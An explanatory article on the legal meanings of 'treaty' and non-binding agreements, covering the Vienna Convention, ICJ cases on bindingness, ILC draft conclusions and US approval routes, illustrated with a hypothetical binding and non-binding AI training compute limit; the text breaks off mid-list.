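# "Treaty" and Non-Binding Agreement in International AI Governance

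## What does "treaty" mean, and why are there two answers?

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement by which states, or states and international organisations, take on legal obligations towards one another. In United States constitutional law, the word covers only agreements that two thirds of the senators present have approved and the President has then ratified, meaning formally accepted on the country's behalf. An agreement can therefore legally bind the United States, and be a treaty to every other government that joined it, without being a treaty under US constitutional law. Governments also make many agreements that create no legal obligations. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence use the same vocabulary, including its double meanings.

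The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Mexico and Canada signed on 17 December 1992, is an example. In Spanish it is called a *tratado*, the ordinary word for a treaty, and its administering office was the Secretariado del Tratado de Libre Comercio de América del Norte. Mexico's Senate approved it by 56 votes to 2, according to The Independent's *Mexico votes in Nafta deal* (1993). The Mexican government also used *tratado* in the decree approving NAFTA's successor, known in English as the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (*Decreto por el que se aprueba el Protocolo*, 2019, in the official gazette, the DOF).

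In the United States, Congress instead approved NAFTA by ordinary legislation, with 234 votes to 200 in the House of Representatives and 61 to 38 in the Senate, as Judge Betty Fletcher (2001) recorded in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States of America*. Two thirds of the 99 senators who voted would have been 66, so on that count NAFTA would have failed as a treaty in the constitutional sense. Lawyers call an agreement approved this way a congressional-executive agreement, and it does not need a two-thirds vote. Smith, Shedd and Murrill (2013), in *Why Certain Trade Agreements Are Approved as Congressional-Executive Agreements Rather Than Treaties*, trace the practice to Congress's express power over tariffs and foreign commerce.

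Labour unions and a group that promotes American-made goods sued to have NAFTA declared void, arguing that the Senate had never approved it by a two-thirds vote. The appeals court declined to decide, holding that the choice of procedure for a commercial agreement of this kind was a political question. But Fletcher added in a footnote that the President had arguably created an international obligation by signing. That obligation would remain, and Mexico and Canada would still have a treaty, even if an American court found NAFTA unconstitutional.

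### The definition in international law

The standard definition is in Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty that entered into force in January 1980. It defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...", whether it consists of one document or several related ones, and "whatever its particular designation". Each part of this definition either excludes some agreements or deliberately includes others.

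The definition covers only written agreements, but a foreign minister's oral promise to a counterpart can bind the minister's state just as firmly if both sides intend it to. It is then a binding agreement that falls outside the definition of a treaty. The definition also covers agreements made up of several related documents. This includes the exchange of notes, a common and quick method in which each government keeps a letter signed by the other and the two letters together form the agreement.

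"Between States" is narrower than current usage, because international organisations also make treaties. A second Vienna Convention, of 1986, extends the definition to them, but it had not entered into force when the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* appeared in 1999. "Governed by international law" excludes contracts that two governments, or two of their agencies, sign under one country's domestic law. For this reason, Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* does not class such contracts as international agreements, even if they are enforceable.

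The definition does not include the word "binding", but the first condition the United Nations Treaty Collection lists is that a treaty must be binding, meaning that the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. Lawyers usually read this intention into the phrase "governed by international law", because a text meant only to state shared hopes contains nothing for that law to govern. Establishing what the parties intended is harder and has its own tests.

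The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but Stephen Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, that American courts and the executive branch regard much of it as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do from a sense of obligation. One witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that this was the executive's opinion, and that in the Senate's opinion the Convention departs from custom in important respects. The dispute does not affect the basic meaning of "treaty" in international law, where, Mulligan writes, "treaty" and "international agreement" are synonyms for any binding agreement.

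### Titles are only titles

Readers most often forget the phrase "whatever its particular designation" in the definition. Convention, pact, protocol, charter, covenant and memorandum of understanding are names that negotiators choose for a document, not separate classes of law, and the title normally has no overriding legal effect.

An agreement's name does give some information about it. Negotiators tend to use "convention" for a formal treaty open to many states and "charter" for something solemn, such as the founding treaty of an international organisation. A "protocol" usually supplements an earlier treaty. For instance, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific duties to protect the ozone layer under a general framework convention that states had concluded two years earlier. A "memorandum of understanding" typically deals with operational or technical detail and needs no ratification.

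These habits have too many exceptions to be treated as rules, and two documents with the same title can differ in whether they are legally binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection includes memoranda of understanding among binding instruments, yet governments also give that title to texts they do not intend to be binding. "Declaration" is an even less reliable guide. Negotiators often choose it to signal that they are not creating obligations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty.

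"Treaty" is sometimes only a title. States have tended, inconsistently, to reserve it for serious or ceremonial matters such as peace, borders and extradition. By 1999 they were using it far less than before, and they called the great majority of binding instruments "agreements". Searching for AI treaties only by the word "treaty" in the title would therefore miss most of them.

### The American sense

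The Constitution gives the President power to make treaties with the "Advice and Consent of the Senate", if two thirds of the senators present concur. An agreement made this way is best called a *Senate treaty*, to distinguish it from treaties in general.

The President ratifies treaties, although people regularly say that the Senate does. Frederic Kirgis (1997) stresses in *International Agreements and U.S. Law* that the Senate consents, and the President then decides whether to ratify. Presidents have left several agreements unratified after the Senate approved them, and those agreements are not in force for the United States. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and under established practice the President may not ratify without accepting them.

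Treaties approved by the Senate have made up less than 7 per cent of United States international agreements since the Second World War, according to scholarly estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Some, such as NAFTA, rest on legislation passed by both houses of Congress. Others, called sole executive agreements, rest only on the President's own constitutional powers. Domestic law and policy determine which route is used, and according to Brookings, all of them are equally capable of creating obligations under international law.

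"Treaty" has kept two meanings mostly because the people who use the word have different problems. An international lawyer wants to know whether one state owes something to another, and it makes little difference to that question which legislators voted. An American constitutional lawyer wants to know who inside the United States had to agree first. History adds to the confusion. The Constitution forbids the individual American states to make "treaties" with foreign powers but lets them make "agreements or compacts" if Congress consents, so its drafters evidently had some distinction in mind. The Supreme Court has acknowledged that the drafters' meaning was soon lost, and Fletcher observed with some surprise that the Court has never said what separates a treaty from an agreement or compact.

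Even American law does not always use the narrow sense. In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), the Supreme Court interpreted a statute that barred a form of discrimination except where a "treaty" permitted it, and read the word to include executive agreements. It had read another statute in a similar way in 1912. "Treaty" may therefore have a broader meaning in an Act of Congress than in the Constitution, so a reader has to check which meaning applies.

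### Loose talk, and the trouble with "agreement"

Outside legal writing, people also use "treaty" in a third sense, to mean any serious deal between governments. Someone who calls for "a treaty" in this sense may have no view on whether it should be legally binding, let alone whether the Senate should vote on it. Kirgis was already complaining in 1997 of confusion "in the media and elsewhere" about whether the word means the same in both kinds of law. The loose sense is fine in conversation, but it becomes a problem when a listener takes it for one of the strict senses.

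Using "agreement" instead of "treaty" does not help much. The Congressional Research Service sets out a sensible rule: "international agreement" means a binding commitment, and "international instrument" covers every commitment, binding or not. One page later, the same document describes the United States concluding "agreements" with its counterparts through non-binding instruments. This shows how hard the rule is to follow in ordinary English, where two people who settle on something have made an agreement whether or not it is legally binding. Congress faced the same difficulty when it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required the President to submit an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme for review regardless of whether it was binding.

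GlobaLex's *An Introduction to Sources for Treaty Research* says that international agreements "are not treaties", because it reserves the phrase "international agreements" for executive agreements in the American context. Mulligan treats the two terms as synonyms, which is also defensible because he is describing usage in international law rather than American law.

A workable vocabulary needs only a few terms. "Instrument" can mean any text that states agree on. "Treaty", without a qualifier, is a written instrument that binds under international law, and "Senate treaty" is the American subset. A "non-binding agreement", or political commitment, is a text in which states set out shared intentions without legal obligation. The word "non-binding" should not be dropped, because "agreement" alone does not show whether a text is legally binding.

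### From text to obligation

The first formal step toward a binding treaty is *adoption*, which fixes the form and content of the text. Adoption generally requires every participating state to agree, but a treaty conference can adopt the text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that votes for adoption has not yet promised to follow the treaty.

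*Signature* comes next, and its effect depends on the treaty. For routine bilateral matters, a signature is often definitive, meaning it binds the state with no further step. Where signature is subject to ratification, signing authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue toward ratification, but does not commit it to the treaty's terms. Signing does immediately oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

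The next step, usually after an interval, is *ratification*, by which the state tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. Governments use the interval to get whatever approval their constitutions require and to pass any laws they need to comply. Two states normally exchange ratification documents, but when a treaty has many parties, each state deposits its document with a custodian, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A state that never signed can usually join later by *accession*, which has the same effect as ratification.

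The vote in a national parliament takes place during that interval and is separate from ratification, though journalists often call it that. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the House of Representatives had "ratified" NAFTA, which the House had no power to do.

*Entry into force* is the moment from which a treaty binds. The text typically requires a certain number of ratifications, sometimes including particular kinds of state, and sometimes a waiting period afterwards. If the text sets no condition, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must consent first. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. NAFTA entered into force on 1 January 1994, just over a year after it was signed, while the Vienna Convention took more than ten years. States that want to start sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally.

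A country reported to have "signed a treaty" may therefore be under a full legal obligation, or may have little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Only states, and international organisations with the power to make treaties, can be parties to a treaty. A company can sign a contract with a government, or make a public promise alongside several governments, but neither makes it a party. Treaties affect companies indirectly. States promise one another that firms under their jurisdiction will do something or refrain from it, and each state must then ensure this through its own law. Since private firms develop many of the most capable AI systems, most treaty limits on AI development would have to work this way.

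For an AI agreement that includes the United States, four kinds of text cover most of the possibilities. (A further kind, the executive agreement made under an existing Senate treaty, gets the same two answers as the other executive agreements.)

| Kind of text | Basis in the United States | A treaty in international law? | A treaty in the US constitutional sense? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
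| Senate treaty | Consent of two thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the President | Yes | Yes | Jay Treaty with Great Britain (1790s) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary legislation of both houses, before or after the negotiations | Yes | No | NAFTA (1992) |
| Sole executive agreement | The President's own constitutional powers | Yes, if in writing | No | Vietnam Peace Agreement (1973) |
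| Non-binding agreement | No Senate consent; the President claims authority to make it without Congress | No | No | Rio Declaration (1992) |

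## How can one tell whether a text is legally binding?

A text is legally binding on states if they intended it to create rights or obligations under international law. The Vienna Convention gives no method for determining their shared intention, so courts infer it from the words the governments agreed on, how the text came about, and how each government treated it afterwards, rather than from what a minister privately had in mind.

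Most of the method comes from cases about whether a court has the power to hear a dispute. An international court needs the consent of both states, so a state that wants a hearing may claim that an earlier text contains the other's consent, while a state that wants to avoid one may claim that an earlier text committed both to settle the dispute another way. Either argument works only if the text is binding.

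### Four disputed texts

In the 1970s Greece and Turkey both claimed rights to parts of the Aegean seabed. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled. In it they said they had decided that the International Court of Justice should resolve the seabed question. Greece went to the court alone the next year and argued that Turkey had consented to this in the communiqué.

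In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, said it knew of no rule preventing a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. Whether this one was binding depended on its terms and the circumstances in which the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had drawn it up. Before they met, Turkey had written of submitting the dispute jointly, under a special agreement that the two governments would negotiate, and diplomats kept discussing such an agreement afterwards. The court concluded that the prime ministers had not made an immediate, unconditional commitment to let either state sue alone, so it could not hear the case.

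In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ reached the opposite conclusion about a text that looked hardly more formal. Saudi Arabia was mediating a dispute between the two states over islands and a maritime boundary. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the three foreign ministers signed minutes of their discussions. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, extended the Saudi king's mediation until May 1991, and provided that the parties could then take the matter to the ICJ. Qatar did so that July. Bahrain's foreign minister replied that he had been willing to sign only a record of a political understanding and had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He added that under Bahrain's constitution, a treaty about territory needed legislation before it took effect.

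The Court declined to investigate what either minister had intended. It reasoned that the minutes did more than summarise a conversation, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some for immediate application. A minister who signs such a text cannot later say that he meant only a political statement. Bahrain also argued that Qatar seemed to have doubted the minutes' status too, since it had waited about six months to register them with the United Nations. The Court answered that late registration does not affect whether an agreement is valid.

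The third text was a memorandum of understanding that Kenya and Somalia signed in April 2009, in which each promised not to object while a UN commission considered the other's claim to seabed far offshore. Somalia's parliament rejected it that August. When Somalia sued over the maritime boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum bound both states to settle the dispute by negotiation rather than in court. Somalia denied that the memorandum was in force.

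In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017) the ICJ held that a memorandum between the two states was a treaty. Its last paragraph provided that it "shall enter into force upon its signature", which the judges took as a sign that it was binding. The Somali minister had written authority from his prime minister. Kenya registered the memorandum with the UN in June 2009, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. But a binding text may not contain the obligation that one side claims. Kenya lost its objection to the Court's jurisdiction because the Court read the relevant paragraph as leaving the two states free to use other means of settlement, including the Court itself.

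China made a similar argument against the Philippines. In 2002 China and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, in which they "undertake" to resolve their disputes through friendly consultations and negotiations. When the Philippines began arbitration in 2013, China refused to take part but published a paper arguing that this undertaking was a binding promise to negotiate and therefore ruled out arbitration.

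The tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration disagreed in its 2015 award on jurisdiction, holding that the states had not intended the declaration to be a binding agreement on how to settle disputes. It looked for a clear intention to establish rights and obligations. It accepted that the declaration had some of the outward features of a treaty, such as a preamble and signatures, but much of the text reaffirmed duties the states already had, and other parts described what the signatories might explore or would work towards. The tribunal also gave heavy weight to the record of the negotiations, including a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's description of the planned text in 2000 as a political document and not a legal one for solving specific disputes.

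A title or a signature would not have predicted these results, since the signed minutes were binding and the signed declaration was not. The South China Sea text used "undertake", a verb that lawyers usually treat as a mark of obligation, but it was not binding because so much of the surrounding evidence was against it.

### The usual evidence and its weight

No court has set a scale for weighing the evidence. The weights in this table are based on how judges have used each kind of evidence and on the official guidance discussed below the table.

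| Evidence | Suggests a binding text | Suggests a non-binding text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of legal status | "This agreement is legally binding" | "This text creates no rights or obligations under international law" | Heaviest; normally decisive unless other clauses contradict it |
| Main verbs | "Shall", "agree", "undertake" | "Should", "intend", "seek to" | Considerable if the whole text is consistent; one verb proves little |
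| Start date | "Shall enter into force" | "Will begin on", or no date | Strong when present |
| Disputes | Either side can require arbitration or a court hearing | Consultation only | Strong when present; many treaties have no such clause |
| Leaving | Notice period and formal withdrawal | Participants may stop at any time | Moderate |
| Precision | Duties that an outsider could check | General aims | Moderate |
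| UN registration | One side registers and the other does not object | The text is declared ineligible for registration | Weak alone; stronger with the other side's silence |
| Title and layout | "Agreement", numbered articles | "Declaration", numbered paragraphs | Weak |
| Negotiations and later conduct | Officials present it to others as a treaty | Officials call it political | Can decide the matter when the wording is mixed |

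Even careful drafters have trouble with the verbs because governments follow different conventions. British officials commonly write "will" in texts they regard as non-binding, while readers in other countries may take "will" for a promise. A binding treaty can also contain sentences that create no obligation. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but its sentence on economy-wide emission targets for developed countries uses "should", which replaced "shall" in the last hours of the negotiations. The verbs therefore help a reader decide both whether the whole text is binding and what a particular sentence requires.

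Registration with the UN is only limited evidence that a text is binding. Article 102 of the UN Charter tells member states to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. But a government can submit a text on its own, and the UN Secretariat's acceptance does not determine the text's legal status. A statement in the text that it is not eligible for registration is more informative, because all the participants have to agree to it. Thirty-five states included such a statement in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War text on security and human rights in Europe.

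The United States has a test in a regulation, 22 CFR 181.2, so that the State Department can tell which texts it must report to Congress as international agreements. The department's 1981 version had five criteria. The parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations that intend to be legally bound, and there must be at least two of them. The arrangement must be significant, and its terms must be specific enough for someone to judge whether a party has performed. The fifth criterion, form, is not normally important, although leaving out the customary final clauses may show that the parties did not mean to be bound.

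The regulation's example of insufficient specificity is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is too vague to be a binding agreement. According to the regulation, however, some provisions of the UN Charter are about as general and still bind, because the parties intended them to. If a text does not mention which legal system governs it, international law is presumed to apply. This presumption helps distinguish a treaty from a contract under domestic law, but it does not mean that the United States presumes every document to be binding.

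The significance criterion shows that the regulation is partly an administrative tool. Congress does not need to hear about every small arrangement between two agencies, but under international law two states can make a binding agreement about something trivial. The department amended the regulation in 2023, after Congress extended the reporting duty to some non-binding instruments.

The *Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (2020) of the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States, are for governments in general. They distinguish treaties, political commitments and contracts, and have a separate category for agreements between ministries or regional governments, which could be any of the three. The evidence of a text's status is the usual language, final clauses, circumstances and later practice. The guidelines differ from the American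 regulation mainly in emphasis. The regulation sets out how one government's lawyers should classify a text, while the guidelines recommend that the governments on both sides agree on its status and state it in the text. That advice is more useful for an international AI agreement, because an American classification does not show how China or the European Union understands the same document.

### The International Law Commission's draft

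The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law, took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and assigned the topic to Mathias Forteau, a French member. *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024) set out the issues without proposing rules. Some fifty delegations then commented in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. According to *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), most of them thought the work useful but wanted the Commission to explain existing practice without prescribing anything, since flexibility is the main attraction of non-binding agreements.

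His second report contained six draft conclusions. A UN funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session, so its members did not debate them until 2026, together with a third report. The Drafting Committee reduced them to five that May. Its chair, Fife, presented the five to the Commission on 5 June in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026). Santalova, an assistant to the Russian member, writes in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission provisionally adopted them.

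People disagreed even about the name of the topic. In some governments' own manuals, "agreement" means a treaty, and officials call everything else an "arrangement" or an "instrument". Russia speaks of "international intergovernmental acts that are not treaties". The Argentine member was among those who argued for keeping "agreement". Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, argued that "instrument" is too broad because it would include a communiqué of purely political declarations, whereas an agreement contains some mutual commitment even when nobody is legally bound. The Commission kept "agreement" and added a paragraph to reassure states that this does not affect what the word means in their own law or in any other international text.

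The third draft conclusion defines a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. Fife explains that "as such" allows for indirect legal relevance. A non-binding text may, for instance, help interpret a treaty or have effects in a country's domestic law.

Under the fourth, whether an agreement is binding "depends on the intention of the participants thereto", and without an intention to be bound it is not. Participants may state their intention expressly. If they do not, an interpreter can infer it from a set of indicators, assessed as a whole and case by case. The Drafting Committee changed Forteau's original phrase "in the absence of any intention" to refer to "an intention", to make clear that the participants must share a single intention, so one government's sincere belief that it was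 making a treaty is not enough.

The indicators are still missing from the fourth conclusion, which has blank cross-references in their place. Forteau is due to propose them in 2027, probably as a non-exhaustive list. Oyarzábal found this delay puzzling, given how much research and comment Forteau already had, and asked for a list in 2026. His request has a practical basis, because governments mostly need help while they are writing a text, and telling negotiators that everything depends on intention gives them little guidance.

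Under the fifth conclusion, as adopted, a statement in the agreement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the parties' intention. Forteau originally proposed that an express indication of status by all the parties was "sufficient". Oyarzábal opposed softening the rule, arguing that there is no reason to doubt an intention the parties have put into words, and that bringing in other evidence weakens the priority of those words. Members who favored the change worried that governments could write a text full of legal obligations and then disclaim them in one line. Santalova adds that people who are not lawyers often draft these texts, so contradictions do occur.

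"Normally" is probably the better choice. If two states say in one clause that they are not bound but give each other a right to compulsory arbitration in the next, an interpreter has to make sense of both clauses. Members could not agree whether a disclaimer creates a presumption, but the practical difference seems small, because a clear disclaimer in an otherwise consistent text settles the question on either view.

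Some texts are binding only in part. During the debate, one member cited the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, which deal with crime at sea. According to Santalova, each expressly states that it is non-binding except for one provision, which concerns mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and consultations in the Jeddah Amendment. Forteau had written in his third report that a single binding provision makes the whole text a treaty. After hearing these examples, he promised to address such exceptions in the commentary.

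The Commission completed its annual report on 30 July 2026, and the final version appeared on 14 September. The Sixth Committee began debating it on 26 October. The draft conclusions are provisional and not binding, but government lawyers are likely to consult them, as they have consulted the Commission's earlier work on treaties.

### When the text is silent and the governments disagree

The most difficult disputes arise when a text does not state its status and one government calls it a treaty while the other calls it a political understanding. There is no agreed default for such cases. The Commission's members did not want anyone to infer that a text is binding merely because it lacks a disclaimer. Fife also explains that the Drafting Committee wrote that intention "can" be established from the indicators partly because it might not always be possible to find a common intention.

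Read together, the draft conclusions suggest that an agreement is not binding unless the evidence shows a shared intention to be bound. The *South China Sea* tribunal's requirement of a "clear" intention supports this reading. *Qatar v. Bahrain* is consistent with it, because although Bahrain lost despite its minister's denial, the Court found the evidence of intention in the signed text. The government that claims a treaty exists has to show commitments to which both sides agreed. Once it has done so, the other government cannot avoid them by testifying about what it privately intended.

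Two later ICJ judgments involved texts that did not meet that standard. In *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), Bolivia relied partly on a declaration that the two countries' presidents had signed in 1975. The Court accepted that such a document could be a treaty, but found that its language, which stressed fraternity and solidarity, was political. In *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea* (2025), Gabon relied on the "Bata Convention", which two presidents had signed in 1974 and which appeared to divide islands and waters between their countries. A note on the document provided for some articles to be redrafted later, and neither state relied on it in the negotiations that followed until Gabon produced it in 2003. The Court held that it was not a treaty with legal force. Forteau took the ruling as support for his approach, but several members, including Fife, warned against reading too much into it because the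 issue was whether the text was a treaty or only a draft of one.

The Commission has not resolved how later conduct bears on whether a text is binding. Officials who treat a text as binding for years may be revealing what they intended at the start, or they may have changed their minds. Oyarzábal doubts that practice can turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty. He argues that States might take on a new obligation through their conduct, but that it would exist separately from the old text. He also worries that a government could avoid a parliamentary vote its constitution requires by signing something "non-binding" and then treating it as law. Using conduct only as evidence of the original intention, and not to convert the text, would meet much of this concern.

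Usually no court decides whether a text is legally binding. For years the United States regarded many of its defence memoranda with the United Kingdom as binding, while the United Kingdom regarded them as non-binding. As close allies, they could tolerate this disagreement. If two rivals disagreed about whether a limit on AI was legally binding, the disagreement would probably surface at the worst moment, when one accused the other of breaking the limit.

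### One limit on AI training, drafted twice

Negotiators can avoid most of this by drafting consistently. Suppose that several states want to limit training compute, the amount of calculation that a developer uses to train an AI model, and choose a threshold of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The wording below is invented. A binding version could read:

> Article 3. Each Party shall ensure that no person within its jurisdiction trains an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless that Party has first licensed the training under Article 4.
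>
> Article 12. If the Parties cannot settle a dispute about this Agreement within six months, any of them may submit it to arbitration. This Agreement shall enter into force thirty days after three States have ratified it. A Party may withdraw by giving twelve months' written notice.

A non-binding version of the same limit could read:

> Paragraph 3. Each Participant intends to ensure that no person within its jurisdiction trains an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless that Participant has first licensed the training as described in paragraph 4.
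>
> Paragraph 12. The Participants expect to resolve any difference over this Declaration by consultation. They intend to begin applying it on 1 March 2027. A Participant may stop applying it at any time and should, where possible, tell the others twelve months beforehand. This Declaration creates no rights or obligations under international law and is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the Charter of the United Nations.

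The threshold, the people it covers and the need for a licence are the same in both. A non-binding limit can be as exact as a binding one, and an inspector could check compliance with either in the same way.

The most important change is from "shall ensure" to "intends to ensure". With "shall", each state is obliged to the others to achieve the result, so a developer's unlicensed training run could put its government in breach. With "intends", each government only describes its present plan, which it can abandon without breaking a legal promise. "Should ensure" would also have been non-binding, but it would have set a standard for everyone rather than described each government's plan.

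"Party" becomes "Participant" because the Vienna Convention uses "party" for a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force. "Under Article 4" becomes "as described in paragraph 4" so that the licence does not seem to draw legal authority from the text. The changes from "Agreement" to "Declaration" and from articles to paragraphs are weak evidence on their own, but they remove wording that could wrongly suggest the text is binding.

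In the final provisions, "dispute" becomes "difference" and arbitration becomes consultation, because arbitrators deciding a claim would need legal obligations to apply. "Shall enter into force" becomes "intend to begin applying it", which avoids the phrase that counted against Somalia. Ratification disappears because there is no legal commitment to consent to. Twelve months' notice becomes a courtesy rather than a condition of leaving. The last sentence of the non-binding version matters more than all the other changes combined, which are there to avoid contradicting it.

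The main risk for drafters is mixing binding and non-binding wording. If the negotiators kept the binding version and only replaced "shall ensure" with "intends to ensure", the text would provide for ratification, entry into force and arbitration but contain no clear duty for the arbitrators to enforce. If they kept the binding articles and added the disclaimer below them, the disclaimer would normally prevail under the Commission's draft, but a government that wanted to dispute it would have arguments. States that want only part of the text to bind can follow the Yaoundé Code and name that part. For example, they could leave the compute limit as a stated intention and expressly bind themselves to consult one another before anyone exceeds it.

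## Who has to approve an agreement before it binds a state?

Before a state can ratify the binding version of the training limit, its government needs domestic approval, and the requirements vary widely between states. In the United States, the agreement could need anywhere from 67 Senate votes to no vote at all, depending on which legal route the President chooses.

An agreement usually still binds a state whose government skipped a required domestic approval. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke a breach of its own law to invalidate its consent only if the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A President who makes a promise without domestic authority may therefore leave the country with an obligation it cannot carry out.

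### The American routes

The table gives the votes each route needs if there are no vacancies and every member votes.

| Route | House of Representatives | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | No vote | 67 |
| Congressional-executive agreement, approved after the negotiations | 218 | 51, once 60 have voted to end debate |
| Congressional-executive agreement, authorised in advance | No new vote | No new vote |
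| Executive agreement under an earlier Senate treaty | No new vote | No new vote |
| Sole executive agreement | No vote | No vote |
| Non-binding agreement | No vote | No vote |

The two-thirds rule for a *Senate treaty* lets 34 senators defeat one, and sometimes they can block it without a vote. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and it was still there when Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties’ End*, blamed the delay on a small but determined opposition. She compared lawmaking procedures in nearly every country and found almost none like the American one. Most states approve international agreements the same way they pass domestic laws.

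Presidents now rarely submit treaties to the Senate. Between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties with Senate consent and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count cited in *Introductory Note to Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act* (Bradley, 2024). The Clinton administration submitted about 23 treaties a year to the Senate, George W. Bush's about 12 and Obama's about 5, according to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023). The first Trump administration submitted five in three and a half years. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

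Some subjects still go to the Senate by custom. Mulligan lists mutual defence, extradition, human rights, taxation, final boundary settlements and arms control. For arms control, a statute also generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or by legislation. Congress used ordinary legislation in 1972 to approve the first interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. The Senate has repeatedly declared that it will consider such limits only as Senate treaties, but the statute allows either route. An AI agreement that restricted the armed forces' own systems could fall under this statute, but one that restricted only commercial developers probably would not.

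Congress usually approves a *congressional-executive agreement* in advance. In 1792 it allowed the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices, and in 2018 the CLOUD Act allowed the executive to make data-sharing agreements with certain countries. Unless Congress passed a similar statute on AI, a President using this route for a training limit would have to negotiate the agreement first and then ask Congress to approve it, as with NAFTA.

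Approving an agreement after it is negotiated takes a simple majority in each house, and the Vice President can break a tie in the Senate. But Senate rules normally require 60 senators to end debate, so 41 can block the vote. For trade agreements, Congress has often passed "fast track" legislation that limits debate, so a simple majority is enough. Without it, this route needs only seven fewer senators than a Senate treaty, and it also needs the House. It is much easier than a Senate treaty when the President's party controls the House, but otherwise may be no easier.

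Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether the two routes are interchangeable. The best-known modern argument that they are not comes from Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar who objected to the trade agreements of the 1990s. Williams summarises it in *Text and Structure in Historical Context* (2022). The Constitution sets special requirements for making treaties, and Tribe argues that interpreters should presume that whoever uses a power must meet the requirements attached to it. In his view, neither convenience, nor a long habit of avoiding the requirements, nor ambiguity in the text excuses anyone from them.

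Hathaway takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that almost everything the United States does by Senate treaty should go through both houses instead. That process includes the House, gives less power to a small minority and rarely requires separate implementing legislation later. Her argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text, and she does not regard a general authorisation passed years earlier as equivalent. She also found that practice fits neither camp's theory. Trade agreements go through both houses, human rights agreements go to the Senate, and investment agreements have gone both ways, a pattern she attributes to historical accident.

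A third view, which Mulligan attributes to John Yoo, requires a Senate treaty only for matters outside Congress's listed powers, such as alliances and arms control, and allows ordinary legislation for commerce. On this view, the nature of an AI agreement would determine how it must be approved. A licensing scheme for commercial developers looks like regulation of commerce, while a cap that two rivals accept because each fears the other's weapons looks more like arms control, even if the two texts are almost the same. No court has settled which theory is right, and after the NAFTA case it is doubtful that one will.

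An *executive agreement under an earlier Senate treaty* needs no new vote because the Senate has already approved the power to make it. For example, a series of treaties with Mexico created a boundary and water commission whose decisions the United States can accept one by one. A Senate treaty on AI could similarly let the President accept new compute thresholds from a technical body as training methods change. The treaty would need to grant this power clearly, since senators have complained before that an executive agreement went beyond the treaty that was supposed to authorize it.

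A *sole executive agreement* needs no vote, but according to Brookings, the President can use one only for obligations he can meet on his own constitutional authority. The accepted examples mostly involve recognising foreign governments and settling claims between countries. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt did both when he recognised the Soviet Union and took over its claims to certain Russian assets in America.

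Presidents claim authority to make *non-binding agreements* on practically any topic. The Constitution does not mention such agreements, and Bradley and his co-authors find no settled account of where the power to make them comes from. They think the best explanation is the President's control of diplomacy. If he can tell a foreign government what he intends to do, he can presumably say so in a joint document. The Supreme Court has never considered the question.

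### How the State Department picks a route

The executive branch makes the choice through the *Circular 175 procedure*, named after a 1955 State Department circular. An agency that wants to make a binding agreement must ask the department for permission to negotiate and, once there is a text, for permission to conclude it. The agency then sends the final text to the department. Officials are supposed to consult congressional leaders and committees about significant agreements "as appropriate", which lets the officials decide when and how much to consult.

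To decide between a Senate treaty and an executive agreement, the department considers eight factors:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation;
2. whether it is meant to affect the laws of the individual American states;
3. whether it can take effect without further legislation;
4. what the United States has done with similar agreements;
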